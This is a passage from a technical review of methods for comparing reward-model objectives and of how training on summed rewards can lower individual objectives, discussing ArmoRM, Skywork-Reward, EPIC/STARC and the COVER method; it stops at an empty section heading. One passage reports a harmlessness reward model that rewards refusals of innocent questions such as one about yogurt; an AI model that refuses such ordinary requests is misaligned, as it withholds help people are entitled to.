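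Principal angles compare the spans directly. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one span and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions orthogonal to the pair already found, and so on. To compute them, the auditor puts an orthonormal basis for each span in the columns of Q_1 and Q_2, respectively, and takes the singular values of Q_1ᵀQ_2. *Angles between subspaces and their tangents* (2012) gives the theorem that these singular values are the cosines of the principal angles.

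In the example, both angles are 0°. If the second set were (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the angles would be 0° and 90°, because the spans would share only one direction. The number of zero angles is the number of dimensions the spans share, as *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) explains, and no single angle can fully describe the relationship between the spans. *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) interprets the smallest angle as the closest alignment and the largest as the worst misalignment. If an auditor reported only the smallest angle, almost any two sets with one quality in common would look the same.

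Principal angles don't change if someone rescales the heads or replaces them with linearly independent combinations of themselves, but like the weight cosine, they depend on the scale of the hidden state's coordinates. They should also be compared with the angles expected by chance. For two random sets of five heads in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine is typically about 0.06, but within a 100-dimensional subspace it is about 0.35.

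Near-duplicate heads are also a problem. If helpfulness and correctness have almost the same direction, the small difference between them may be mostly noise, but an orthonormal basis gives it as much weight as the direction they share. One remedy for the scaling problem is to whiten each set's score differences and take the singular values of the covariance between them. These singular values, called canonical correlations, measure how well combinations of one set's scores match combinations of the other's. Near-duplicates can still add noise, so the auditor should compute the correlations on pairs that weren't used for the whitening.

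### Models with different hidden spaces

An auditor can't directly compare weight vectors from separately trained models, even if both vectors have 4,096 coordinates, because the tenth coordinate in one model has no particular relation to the tenth in the other. The auditor has to compare the models' scores on the same responses instead.

Rank correlation is the simplest option. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two models order the same way minus the share they order differently, so 80% agreement gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) uses it to compare how reward models rank the same 7,530 items, and checks other results with Spearman correlation and rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list. The top matters most in best-of-n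 sampling, where two models can agree on nearly every pair and still rank different responses first.

High agreement on a benchmark is also weak evidence of agreement on other text. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that two heads that order a benchmark's pairs the same way get the same accuracy, however much they differ elsewhere.

Researchers in reinforcement learning developed distances between reward functions for more general tasks, where a system moves through many states by taking actions. Two different reward functions can make the same behavior best. One might be twice the other, or they might differ by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ is any function of the state, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count less. The added terms largely cancel over a sequence of steps, so they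 don't change which behavior is best.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores both kinds of difference. It first replaces each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters are randomly drawn states and actions. This removes the shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance,

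D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

A reward model that scores whole responses is a much simpler case. The prompt is the state, and the episode ends after one action, the response. Shaping can only add an amount that depends on the prompt, and EPIC removes that amount by subtracting the average score for the prompt. The EPIC distance then depends only on the same-prompt correlation, and a correlation of 0.6 gives a distance of 0.45.

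EPIC adds an upper bound on regret, the reward that a system loses by optimizing the wrong reward function. Gleave and colleagues prove that this bound is proportional to D and to a factor, K, that reflects how much more often some transition occurs in the optimized systems' behavior than in the audit data. A trained language model may regularly write responses that almost never appear in the audit data, so K could be so large that the bound is useless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a related objection, that EPIC can evaluate learned rewards far from their training data, where their values are inaccurate. Its alternative, DARD, accounts for which transitions are possible.

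*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances with stronger guarantees than EPIC. A STARC distance removes shaping and differences that average out over random next states, then divides each reward by its size and measures how far apart the results are. It is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies (ways of behaving) the same. For environments with finitely many states and actions, it gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret relative to the range of achievable reward, while EPIC gives neither. Single responses have no random next states, so with matching choices of norm and data, the STARC distance is twice the EPIC distance.

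Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. A STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. The absolute values can still be misleading. In a simulated robot arm, the STARC distance estimated from samples was about 0.9 for two equivalent rewards, although the true distance was 0.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) extends this work to cases with few sampled transitions. A survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), recommends such distances when ground-truth rewards are available. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) still uses EPIC to compare vision-language reward models with known rewards.

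### Changing one quality at a time

Correlations can't show whether a head responds to a quality itself or to something that usually accompanies it. A more direct test uses pairs of responses that differ in only one quality. For example, the auditor makes a response longer without adding information and records the change in every score. Repeating this for each objective gives a matrix of average changes, with one row per head and one column per type of edit. If the padded response gains on helpfulness, the helpfulness head rewards length directly. If only the verbosity score changes, any correlation between helpfulness and verbosity scores on ordinary responses probably arises because the qualities they measure occur together in those responses.

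It is hard to change only one attribute of a response. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to do this, but notes that the rewrites only approximate true single-attribute changes. The model might also fix the formatting or grammar, for example. *RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. To measure the effect of length for a long response, it has the model shorten the response and then lengthen the shortened version. It compares these two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so side effects that both share should cancel on average. Side effects that occur only when the model lengthens a text will remain.

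The test needs edits that should change a score as well as edits that shouldn't, because a helpfulness head that gave every response the same score would pass any test for length bias. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this argument for language models that evaluate text, and measure stability under irrelevant edits separately from sensitivity to relevant ones. At settings where the judges were at least 90% stable, their average stability was 0.945, but their sensitivity was only 0.319.

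### Adding a direction to the hidden state

An auditor can also edit the hidden state instead of the text. For a direction v, such as a concept direction or another head's weight vector, the auditor adds αv for several values of α and measures how each head's score changes with α. Dividing each head's slope by the standard deviation of its scores makes the slopes comparable across heads.

If the auditor adds v just before the heads, the experiment only reproduces the dot products w_i·v. Adding v at an earlier layer tests more, because the later layers can amplify it, cancel it or turn it into something else. Nadaf added six concept directions to the hidden states of Skywork-Reward, a reward model with a single head, and found that the reward changed in an almost perfectly straight line with the amount added. The slopes were all between 2.8 and 3 times the concept's cosine with the reward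 direction. A linear head would produce the same pattern for any vectors of equal length added just before it, though Nadaf treats the straight lines as strong evidence that the model represents the concept as a linear direction.

An earlier addition needs controls, since a large enough push in any direction can disrupt the model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares its vector with random and unrelated directions of the same length, and also rescales it to the size of a change that occurs naturally between prompts. The random control can change the conclusion. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), an adapter trained to raise a reward did so during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size.

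*SteerRM* (2026) removes features instead of adding a direction. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features and rebuilds the state from them, and sets the formatting features to zero. Rebuilding is imperfect and can itself change the score, so *SteerRM* also measures the score change from rebuilding alone.

### What to report with a combined score

| Comparison | Question | Unchanged by | Main weakness |
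|---|---|---|---|
| Weight cosines | Does a step along one head move another? | Scaling a head, rotating the space | Depends on the scale of the coordinates |
| Same-prompt score correlations | Do two scores favor the same response? | Scaling a head, constants for each prompt | Holds only for the responses sampled |
| Effective number | How much do the scores overlap overall? | Reversing an objective's sign | Can't tell agreement from conflict |
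| Principal components | Along which directions do responses differ? | Rotating the space | Components need not match named qualities |
| Principal angles | Do two sets of heads span the same directions? | Mixing heads within a set | Sensitive to near-duplicates |
| Kendall's τ | Do two models rank responses alike? | Any order-preserving change of scores | Doesn't focus on the top responses |
| EPIC and STARC | Do two rewards favor the same behavior? | Positive scaling, potential shaping | Bounds may be too loose for language models |
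| One-quality edits | Does a head respond to the quality itself? | Constants added to the scores | Edits have side effects |
| Adding a direction | Does an internal change affect every head? | Constants added to the scores | Can push the model into unnatural states |

Few developers will run all of these for every release. At a minimum, anyone who publishes a combined score should publish its coefficients, including their average and spread if a gating network sets them. They should also publish the matrices of weight cosines and same-prompt correlations, with signs, and describe the prompts and responses used to compute the correlations. Finally, they should report results for each objective separately, so that readers can tell whether a higher total came with a lower safety score.

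## What has been measured in real reward models?

Researchers have published few of these comparisons for working reward models. The most detailed study is by Nadaf, who released the reward-lens library in April 2026 with results for ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward. Both models have 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional hidden states. Skywork-Reward has a single head, so its reward direction is that head's weight vector. For ArmoRM, the library used the unweighted mean of the 19 heads, which leaves out the gating network and the verbosity correction.

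The response pairs came from RewardBench, with 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity, or about 695 per model. As a check, Nadaf ran both models on a separate set of diagnostic pairs. Skywork-Reward scored the right response higher in 93.5% of them and ArmoRM in 94.2%. Some of the study's results come from far fewer than 695 pairs, because one analysis is slow and others used short built-in lists of examples.

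### Concept directions and the averaged head

Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts from pairs of contrasting texts and measured each direction's cosine with the reward direction. Nadaf also added each direction to the hidden state and measured how fast the reward changed, reported as a slope.

| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
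| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

Nadaf concludes that ArmoRM's reward signal "does not align cleanly with any single linear concept direction", and describes its cosines as an order of magnitude smaller than Skywork's. But the highest cosines, 0.340 and 0.080, differ by a factor of 4.25, and averaging 19 heads could produce a difference of that size. Suppose the heads are orthogonal and equally long, and a concept has a cosine of 0.34 with one head and 0 with the rest. By the 1/√k rule, its cosine with the mean is

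0.34 / √19 = 0.078.

So ArmoRM could have a head that matches a concept as well as Skywork's head does, and this measurement would look about the same.

This calculation doesn't prove that such a head exists. If the heads are orthogonal and equal in length, a concept's cosine with the mean is the sum of its 19 separate cosines divided by √19. For a result of 0.080, the separate cosines must add up to about 0.35. One head could account for that whole sum, or every head could have a cosine of 0.018, which is about what random vectors would give. ArmoRM's real heads may also differ in length, which would change the calculation.

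The deciding test is to compare each concept with each of the 19 heads and with the direction ArmoRM uses for each prompt. Six concepts and 19 heads give 114 cosines. If the directions were random, the largest cosine would typically be about 0.04, so a cosine of 0.34 would be obvious. The per-prompt directions would then show whether the model gives much weight to the head with that cosine.

If all 114 cosines were small, Nadaf's reading would be more plausible, but a head can track a concept and still have a low cosine with the concept's direction. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and a head has weights (0.1, 1). If the concept is the head's own score, the concept direction is (10, 1), and its cosine with the head is 0.20. An auditor should also score the contrasting texts with each head, and divide the average gap between their scores by the standard deviation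 of the head's scores.

The slopes are another reason to doubt the mean. The ratio of slope to cosine is nearly constant in Skywork-Reward, but in ArmoRM it ranges from 0.046 for agreement to 0.102 for confidence. Helpfulness and agreement have similar cosines, but the slope for helpfulness is more than twice as large. This may be because the slopes reflect ArmoRM's actual score, which depends on the gating network, while the cosines use the mean.

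Skywork's cosines are also hard to interpret. Confidence and hedging are nearly opposite, yet both have positive cosines of about 0.25. Verbosity has a cosine of 0.323, but in a separate test with three pairs, Skywork-Reward scored longer versions of the same content lower. The positive examples for all six concepts may have something else in common, such as being more fully written. If so, the cosine of 0.340 for agreement may have little to do with agreement.

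Nadaf explains agreement differently, suggesting that the model rewards agreeing with a correct statement but penalizes flattery. Skywork-Reward did strongly penalize flattering answers, but that test had only two pairs. Comparing the six concept directions with each other would be a better check. If the confidence and hedging directions have a high cosine similarity, the extraction has probably picked up something other than the two concepts.

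### Do different qualities use different parts of the network?

Nadaf also computed a direction for each of the four RewardBench qualities. The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.534 to 0.917 in Skywork-Reward and from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM. The library did not label any pair as orthogonal or in conflict in either model.

These are concept directions, so they don't give the angles between ArmoRM's 19 heads. High cosines are also unsurprising, because each direction runs from the worse response to the better one. Suppose every direction combines a shared component of length 2, for general quality, with a specific component of length 1 that is orthogonal to the shared component and to the other specific components. Any two directions then have a cosine of 4 / 5 = 0.8. So although these results show no conflict, objectives such as safety and helpfulness could still conflict on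 responses of similar overall quality.

Nadaf next examined which parts of the network produce the reward. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. For each quality, Nadaf listed the ten blocks that contributed most to the difference in reward between two responses. The overlap between two lists is the number of blocks on both divided by the number on at least one. Any two lists shared nine or ten blocks in Skywork-Reward (an overlap of 0.82 to 1.00) and six to eight in ArmoRM (0.43 to 0.67).

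Nadaf attributes this difference to ArmoRM's multiple objectives, but the analysis projected all four qualities onto the same mean vector, so it didn't compare different heads. Training on 19 objectives also can't have changed the blocks of the network under those heads, because Wang and colleagues kept it frozen. That network came from a Bradley-Terry model, which RLHFlow names as FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. Running the same analysis on FsfairX would be a good control, because if its lists differ as much as ArmoRM's, the multiple objectives aren't the cause.

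The same problem affects a result about depth. Nadaf projected each layer's activations onto the reward direction and recorded where the gap between two responses first reached half its final size. In Skywork-Reward, this happened on average 90% to 93% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair.

| Quality | ArmoRM's average final gap | Average depth at half the gap |
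|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.02 | 64% |
| Verbosity | 0.05 | 68% |
| Helpfulness | 0.08 | 73% |
| Safety | 0.10 | 78% |

Nadaf sees this as a sign of the gating network at work, but projecting onto a fixed mean doesn't involve the gating network. A simpler explanation may be that a random fluctuation in an early layer can more easily reach half of the final gap when that gap is small. In the table, the depth rises with the gap, but four qualities are too few to establish the pattern.

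### Contributions and causal effects

Activation patching tests how the reward would change if one block behaved differently. The researcher runs the model on the preferred response, replaces one block's activations with those from the other response, and records the change in reward. An exact breakdown of the reward by block doesn't show this, because later blocks would react to the replacement.

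Nadaf did this for all 64 blocks and compared the ranking by contribution with the ranking by patching effect. If the largest contributors also had the largest effects, the rank correlation would be close to 1.

| Quality | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Each of the six correlations comes from one response pair, so the means don't describe the 695 pairs. Patching every block takes about 30 minutes per pair, so the full set would take about two weeks per model on the single GPU that Nadaf used. Twenty pairs for each of the three qualities would take about 30 hours and would show whether the correlations are consistently negative or vary around zero.

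On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward blocks contributed most, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points of reward. But patching had the largest effect in the first feed-forward block (30.31), followed by the second (11.53) and the first attention block (6.09). According to Nadaf, the rankings differ because other paths can make up for a change in a late block, while everything after an early block depends on it.

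That is plausible, but an effect of 30.31 is suspiciously large. The average reward gap between two responses in the helpfulness set was 6.4, so the patch probably did more than turn a good response into a worse one. The library copies activations position by position, even though the two responses have different words at the same position, so patching an early block can give the rest of the network a mixture of two texts. Nadaf did not use the library's version of patching that flags unnatural activations here. The result is a good reason not to treat a block's contribution as its causal effect, but it is weak evidence that the two are negatively related.

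### The angles between ArmoRM's own heads

None of these results compares ArmoRM's heads with one another. The only figures that cover both the weights and the scores of all 19 heads appear to come from the blog-post audit mentioned earlier, which is a weak source. A forum automatically rejected it under a rule against work written with language models. It also discusses heads for engagement, relevance and depth, which aren't in RLHFlow's list of the 19 objectives. Its results for individual heads may therefore be attributed to the wrong objectives, but figures calculated across all pairs of heads don't depend on the names.

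The audit found that the weight vectors are nearly orthogonal, but the scores have a mean absolute rank correlation of 0.454 over 1,600 responses. Heads with more similar weights tend to have more similar scores. Across the 171 pairs of heads, the weight cosines have a correlation of about 0.53 with the score correlations and explain 28% of their variation. But the cosines alone would greatly understate how much the scores overlap. With a mean absolute correlation this high, the effective number of objectives can't be higher than about 4.

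We would expect this pattern if hidden states vary mostly along a few directions. Tsoi and Dönmez found high correlations between some of ArmoRM's scores, which also supports the finding that scores overlap, though not the finding about weights. The audit pooled responses to different prompts, so its average may not apply when comparing responses to the same prompt. The average also uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether any objectives conflict.

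Better figures would be easy to get, because ArmoRM's weights are public and same-prompt correlations would require scoring only a few hundred response pairs.

### Training one head on two objectives

Objectives can also conflict in a reward model with a single head. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, published in June 2026, Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic with separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. They used three sizes each of SmolLM2 and GPT-2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each size on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both, with three random seeds each time. The models trained on both have no explicit coefficients, so the balance between the objectives depends on the training data and on what the network learns from it.

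The following accuracies are averages over the models of each kind. XSTest includes unsafe requests and safe requests that merely sound dangerous.

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0% | 96% | 42% |
| XSTest, should refuse | 12% | 99% | 86% |
| XSTest, should respond | 91% | 6% | 64% |
| Average of 17 helpfulness tests | 51% | 44% | 50% |
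| Average of 8 harmlessness tests | 31% | 71% | 61% |

Tanwar and Atanasova measure the loss from mixing objectives by taking the test items that at least one single-objective model got right and computing the share that the mixed model also got right. They call this share retention. It averaged 0.567 on the helpfulness tests and 0.623 on the harmlessness tests, which they interpret as a substantial loss.

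But retention sets a standard that no single model could meet when the two specialists have opposite preferences. The harmlessness model nearly always scores a refusal higher and the helpfulness model nearly always scores an answer higher, so one of them will be right on almost any safety item. Retention then nearly equals the mixed model's accuracy. On the XSTest requests that a model should refuse, for instance, retention was 0.864 and accuracy was 86.1%.

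The mixed models averaged 75% accuracy across the two XSTest sets, weighted equally, compared with 51% for the helpfulness models and 52% for the harmlessness models. Mixing reduced accuracy on dangerous requests, but it made the models much better at distinguishing requests that should be refused from those that should not.

Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs is clearer evidence that mixing the objectives reduces performance. At 135 million parameters, the SmolLM2 specialists scored about 70% on their own parts of the data, while the mixed model scored 64% on both parts. The gap of about 6 points fell to 4 at 360 million parameters and 1 at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models don't show the same trend, with gaps of about 5, 4 and 6 points from smallest to largest. So it is unclear how much of the conflict would remain in a model the size of ArmoRM.

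### Neurons shared by helpfulness and harmlessness

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the cause inside the networks. For each reward model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its training objective. About half of the neurons selected for helpfulness or harmlessness were shared. Setting the shared neurons to zero in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on the harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on the helpfulness tests. Removing the neurons specific to either objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

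This suggests that the mixed model relies heavily on the shared neurons. But neurons that rank highly for both objectives may just be the most active, and removing those would probably do more damage anyway. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of other neurons with similar activity.

In the single-objective models, removing the selected neurons often hurt one kind of test and helped the opposite kind. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons promote their own objective and suppress the other. On XSTest, the harmlessness models' accuracy fell from 99% to 71% on prompts where refusing is correct and rose from 6% to 33% on prompts where responding is correct. The helpfulness models' accuracy rose from 12% to 27% on the first kind of prompt and fell from 91% to 70% on the second. But all four accuracies moved toward 50%, the result of random guessing, which would also happen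 if removing the neurons simply weakened each model's general preference for refusing or responding. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that scores moved closer to zero, which fits this explanation.

A patching experiment gives better evidence of conflict. The specialists and the mixed model start from the same pretrained network, so Tanwar and Atanasova could copy a neuron's activation from either specialist into the mixed model. They scored the neuron +1 if the two copies changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither changed it.

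On the harmlessness tests, the average was −0.500 for the shared neurons and 0.375 for random neurons. If every patch had some effect, −0.500 would mean that the two specialists pushed in opposite directions three quarters of the time. On the helpfulness tests, the averages were −0.039 and 0.088, so there was almost no pattern.

The shared neurons therefore carry different information in the two specialists, at least on safety tests. That doesn't prove that the objectives interfere inside the mixed model, which learned its own activations for those neurons. Those activations may work for both objectives.

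### Agreement between separate reward models

Developers sometimes score each objective with a different reward model, so only the scores can be compared. In October 2026, Lee, Cho and Park compared two rewards this way in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, using responses from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model that they had not yet trained on either reward.

Agreement is the share of response pairs that two reward models rank the same way, which would be 50% by chance. The last column is calculated from the rank correlation and shows how strongly either objective's ranking correlates with the sum of the two rankings. This correlation would be 0.71 if the objectives were unrelated.

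| Responses | Objectives | Agreement | Rank correlation | Correlation with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF dialogue | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 | 0.42 |
| BeaverTails dialogue | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 | 0.41 |
| BeaverTails dialogue | Humor, helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 | 0.53 |
| HH-RLHF dialogue | Humor, helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 | 0.57 |
| Reddit summaries | Summary quality, faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 | 0.64 |
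| Reddit summaries | General preference, faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 | 0.64 |

On dialogue, the harmlessness and helpfulness models disagreed about which response was better in about three pairs out of four. A sum that gives their rankings equal positive weight would therefore track each one rather poorly. On summaries, the disagreement was much closer to the one pair in two expected by chance. Lee and colleagues don't limit the comparison to responses to the same prompt, so some of the conflict may come from differences between prompts. For example, an answer to a dangerous question may score high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, while a refusal does the reverse. The two models might still agree about which of two answers to an ordinary question is better.

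The negative correlations also depend on how these reward models define their objectives. The humor score comes from a classifier that favors short, casual replies, while the helpfulness model favors detailed ones, so length may explain part of the negative correlation between them. Lee and colleagues found a clearer flaw in the harmlessness model, which gave high scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A different harmlessness model penalized the same refusals. The model that scored them highly is a GPT-2 model trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, like some of Tanwar and Atanasova's specialists, which also nearly always preferred refusals.

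This flaw can't explain all of the conflict, because agreement was just as low on BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and refusing is usually correct. For ordinary questions, though, a developer should repeat the comparison with a better harmlessness model before concluding that more helpful responses have to be less safe.

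## What happens to each objective when a language model is trained on the sum?

Training on a combined score should raise that score, but any single objective in it can rise, stall or fall. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang explain part of this with what they call the local covariance law. For a small training step, an objective's average rises if its score covaries positively with the combined score across the model's current responses, and falls if the covariance is negative. The objective's coefficient matters only through its effect on this covariance.

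### Deriving the covariance law

The simplest derivation treats a training step as a reweighting of responses. The model writes response y with probability p(y). The step multiplies that probability by exp(ηR(y)), where R is the combined score and η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This is the exact solution if training maximizes the expected score minus the standard penalty for drifting from the current model, with 1/η as the strength of the penalty. After the step, the average score for objective i is

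E_η[r_i] = E[r_i exp(ηR)] / E[exp(ηR)].

At η = 0, the numerator is E[r_i] and grows at a rate of E[r_i R], while the denominator is 1 and grows at a rate of E[R]. By the quotient rule, the derivative of the average at η = 0 is

E[r_i R] − E[r_i] E[R] = Cov(r_i, R).

With many prompts, the change is η times the average of the covariances within each prompt, plus terms of order η².

Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a model that gives a thorough answer half the time and a curt one half the time. The thorough answer scores 1 for helpfulness and the curt one 0, but the curt one's combined score is 1 point higher. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × (−1) = −0.25, so a step with η = 0.1 should lower average helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.475. The exact reweighting also gives 0.475. After 50 such steps, the model would give the thorough answer less than 1% of the time.

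For linear heads, the law depends on the same quantities as the score correlation. If a is the aggregate direction and Σ is the activation covariance among the model's responses to a prompt, then

Cov(r_i, R) = w_iᵀΣa = c_1 w_iᵀΣw_1 + … + c_k w_iᵀΣw_k.

In ArmoRM, a is the direction w(x) for the prompt x. The angle between w_i and a isn't enough to predict what training will do. In Example B, the weight vectors were (1, 1) and (1, −0.5), and the coordinates had variances of 1 and 9. With equal coefficients, a is (2, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.76 with the second vector. But the second objective's covariance with the total is 2 − 2.25 = −0.25, so training on the total would lower the second objective.

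The same can happen to an objective with a large coefficient. In the three-objective example used earlier for the effective number, safety had a correlation of −0.7 with both helpfulness and correctness, so its covariance with the equally weighted total was −0.4. Helpfulness and correctness each have a covariance of 1 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.9 with that total, so training raises them and lowers safety. If safety's coefficient were above 1.4, safety would rise too, and the other two would still rise if that coefficient were below about 2.3. To first order, training can't lower all three at once, because the covariances, each multiplied by its coefficient, add up to the variance of the total, which is positive. In this example, the variance is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 1.4.

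Real training changes network weights that affect every response to every prompt, so it isn't a pure reweighting. PPO and GRPO also clip their updates, so a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the rewarded direction. Lu and Jiang prove that a small clipped step still won't lower an objective if the unclipped step would raise it by enough relative to what clipping removes. In a simplified setting where training can adjust each response's probability separately, the relevant covariance is between the objective's score and the clipped advantage. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts in the average, but not the sign of the covariance on any one prompt.

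### How often does an objective fall?

Lu and Jiang define cross-objective interference as a decline in one objective from its peak while another improves. They count a decline only if it exceeds both the noise in the curve and 15% of the objective's range. They tested nine ways of combining objectives. Five work on the rewards, including a fixed weighted sum and weights that change during training, and four combine the gradients of the separate objectives. The experiments used six datasets and nine language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Nearly all the rewards were simple rules, not learned heads, so errors in a reward model can't explain the results.

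On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the three rewards were accuracy, clarity (a boxed answer with visible steps) and conciseness. Lu and Jiang ran the nine methods and one of their own on three small Qwen models, using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm without clipping. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. When they used GRPO instead, interference occurred in 21 of 30 runs.

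To check whether the other objectives caused the decline, they also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each objective alone.

| Trained on | Final accuracy | Drop from peak accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

Adding the other two objectives more than doubled the drop in accuracy. But this model's accuracy started at 0.02, so training on the sum still improved it a great deal. The instruction-tuned version's accuracy, however, fell from 0.48 to between 0.38 and 0.46 with every method except one that barely changed the model.

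The losses were larger on other tasks. With fixed equal weights, the share of Python programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On XSum, a summarization dataset, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4.

The conciseness reward probably explains much of this. A response earns it by being shorter than the average of all training responses so far, so the target keeps falling as the model's responses get shorter. All six datasets used this reward. The counts are therefore good evidence that a sum can sacrifice an important objective, but they may overstate how often this would happen with a fixed length limit.

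The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Of the 19 REINFORCE runs with interference, 18 were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the fixed weighted sum caused interference. Among the larger models, accuracy in one set of runs fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B-Base. Lu and Jiang suggest that training is more likely to stall at a poor compromise when the model assigns low probability to the best response, or when the gradients from different tokens cancel. They say this remains a possible explanation because some quantities in the theory require too much computation to calculate for modern language models.

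### Does the sign of the covariance predict the decline?

The sign of the covariance predicted some declines but not the largest ones. It predicted the decline in "helpfulness" on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, where the helpfulness reward was a word count capped at 150. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of training prompts and fell by 0.04, while instruction-following rose by 0.19. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 0.50 to 0.36, even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. Coverage on XSum also collapsed, with a negative covariance on only 1.9% of prompts.

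Lu and Jiang say these misses occur because the law covers only a single update. That can't fully explain them, because a long decline is made up of single updates. If the covariance was positive at nearly all of them, either the actual updates differed from the ideal reweighting or the gains on training prompts didn't carry over to the test prompts. A negative covariance is therefore a useful warning, but an objective can still decline when its covariance is positive.

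### Raising the weight when the covariance is low

Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, sets a target for the covariance between each objective's score and the clipped advantage. It tracks a moving average of that covariance during training. Whenever the average is below the target, COVER multiplies the objective's weight by

exp(rate × (target − average)).

For example, with a target of 0.4, an average of 0.1 and a rate of 0.1, the weight grows by about 3%. If every objective meets its target, the weights don't change. COVER never lowers a weight, but an objective's share of the total falls when another's weight grows.

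The table compares final scores with fixed equal weights and with COVER.

| Task | Objective at risk | Equal weights | COVER | Conciseness, equal weights | Conciseness, COVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Accuracy | 0.358 | 0.435 | 0.959 | 0.859 |
| Python programs | Pass rate | 0.424 | 0.475 | 0.864 | 0.720 |
| Grade-school mathematics | Accuracy | 0.848 | 0.830 | 0.884 | 0.932 |
| XSum | Coverage | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.944 | 0.961 |

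COVER helped when an objective declined gradually, though it somewhat reduced conciseness. It couldn't preserve coverage on XSum, where coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, before the weight had grown much.

The MATH-500 result is also weaker evidence for using covariance than it appears. The covariance of accuracy normally ranged from 0.05 to 0.16, and targets within that range didn't help. The target that worked, 0.40, was too high to reach, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, from 33% of the total to 74%. A preset schedule that raised the weight at a similar pace might have worked as well, and would be a good control. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45, but a target of 0.20 left it at 0.28, so the right target doesn't transfer between models.

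### How GRPO gives different rewards the same advantage

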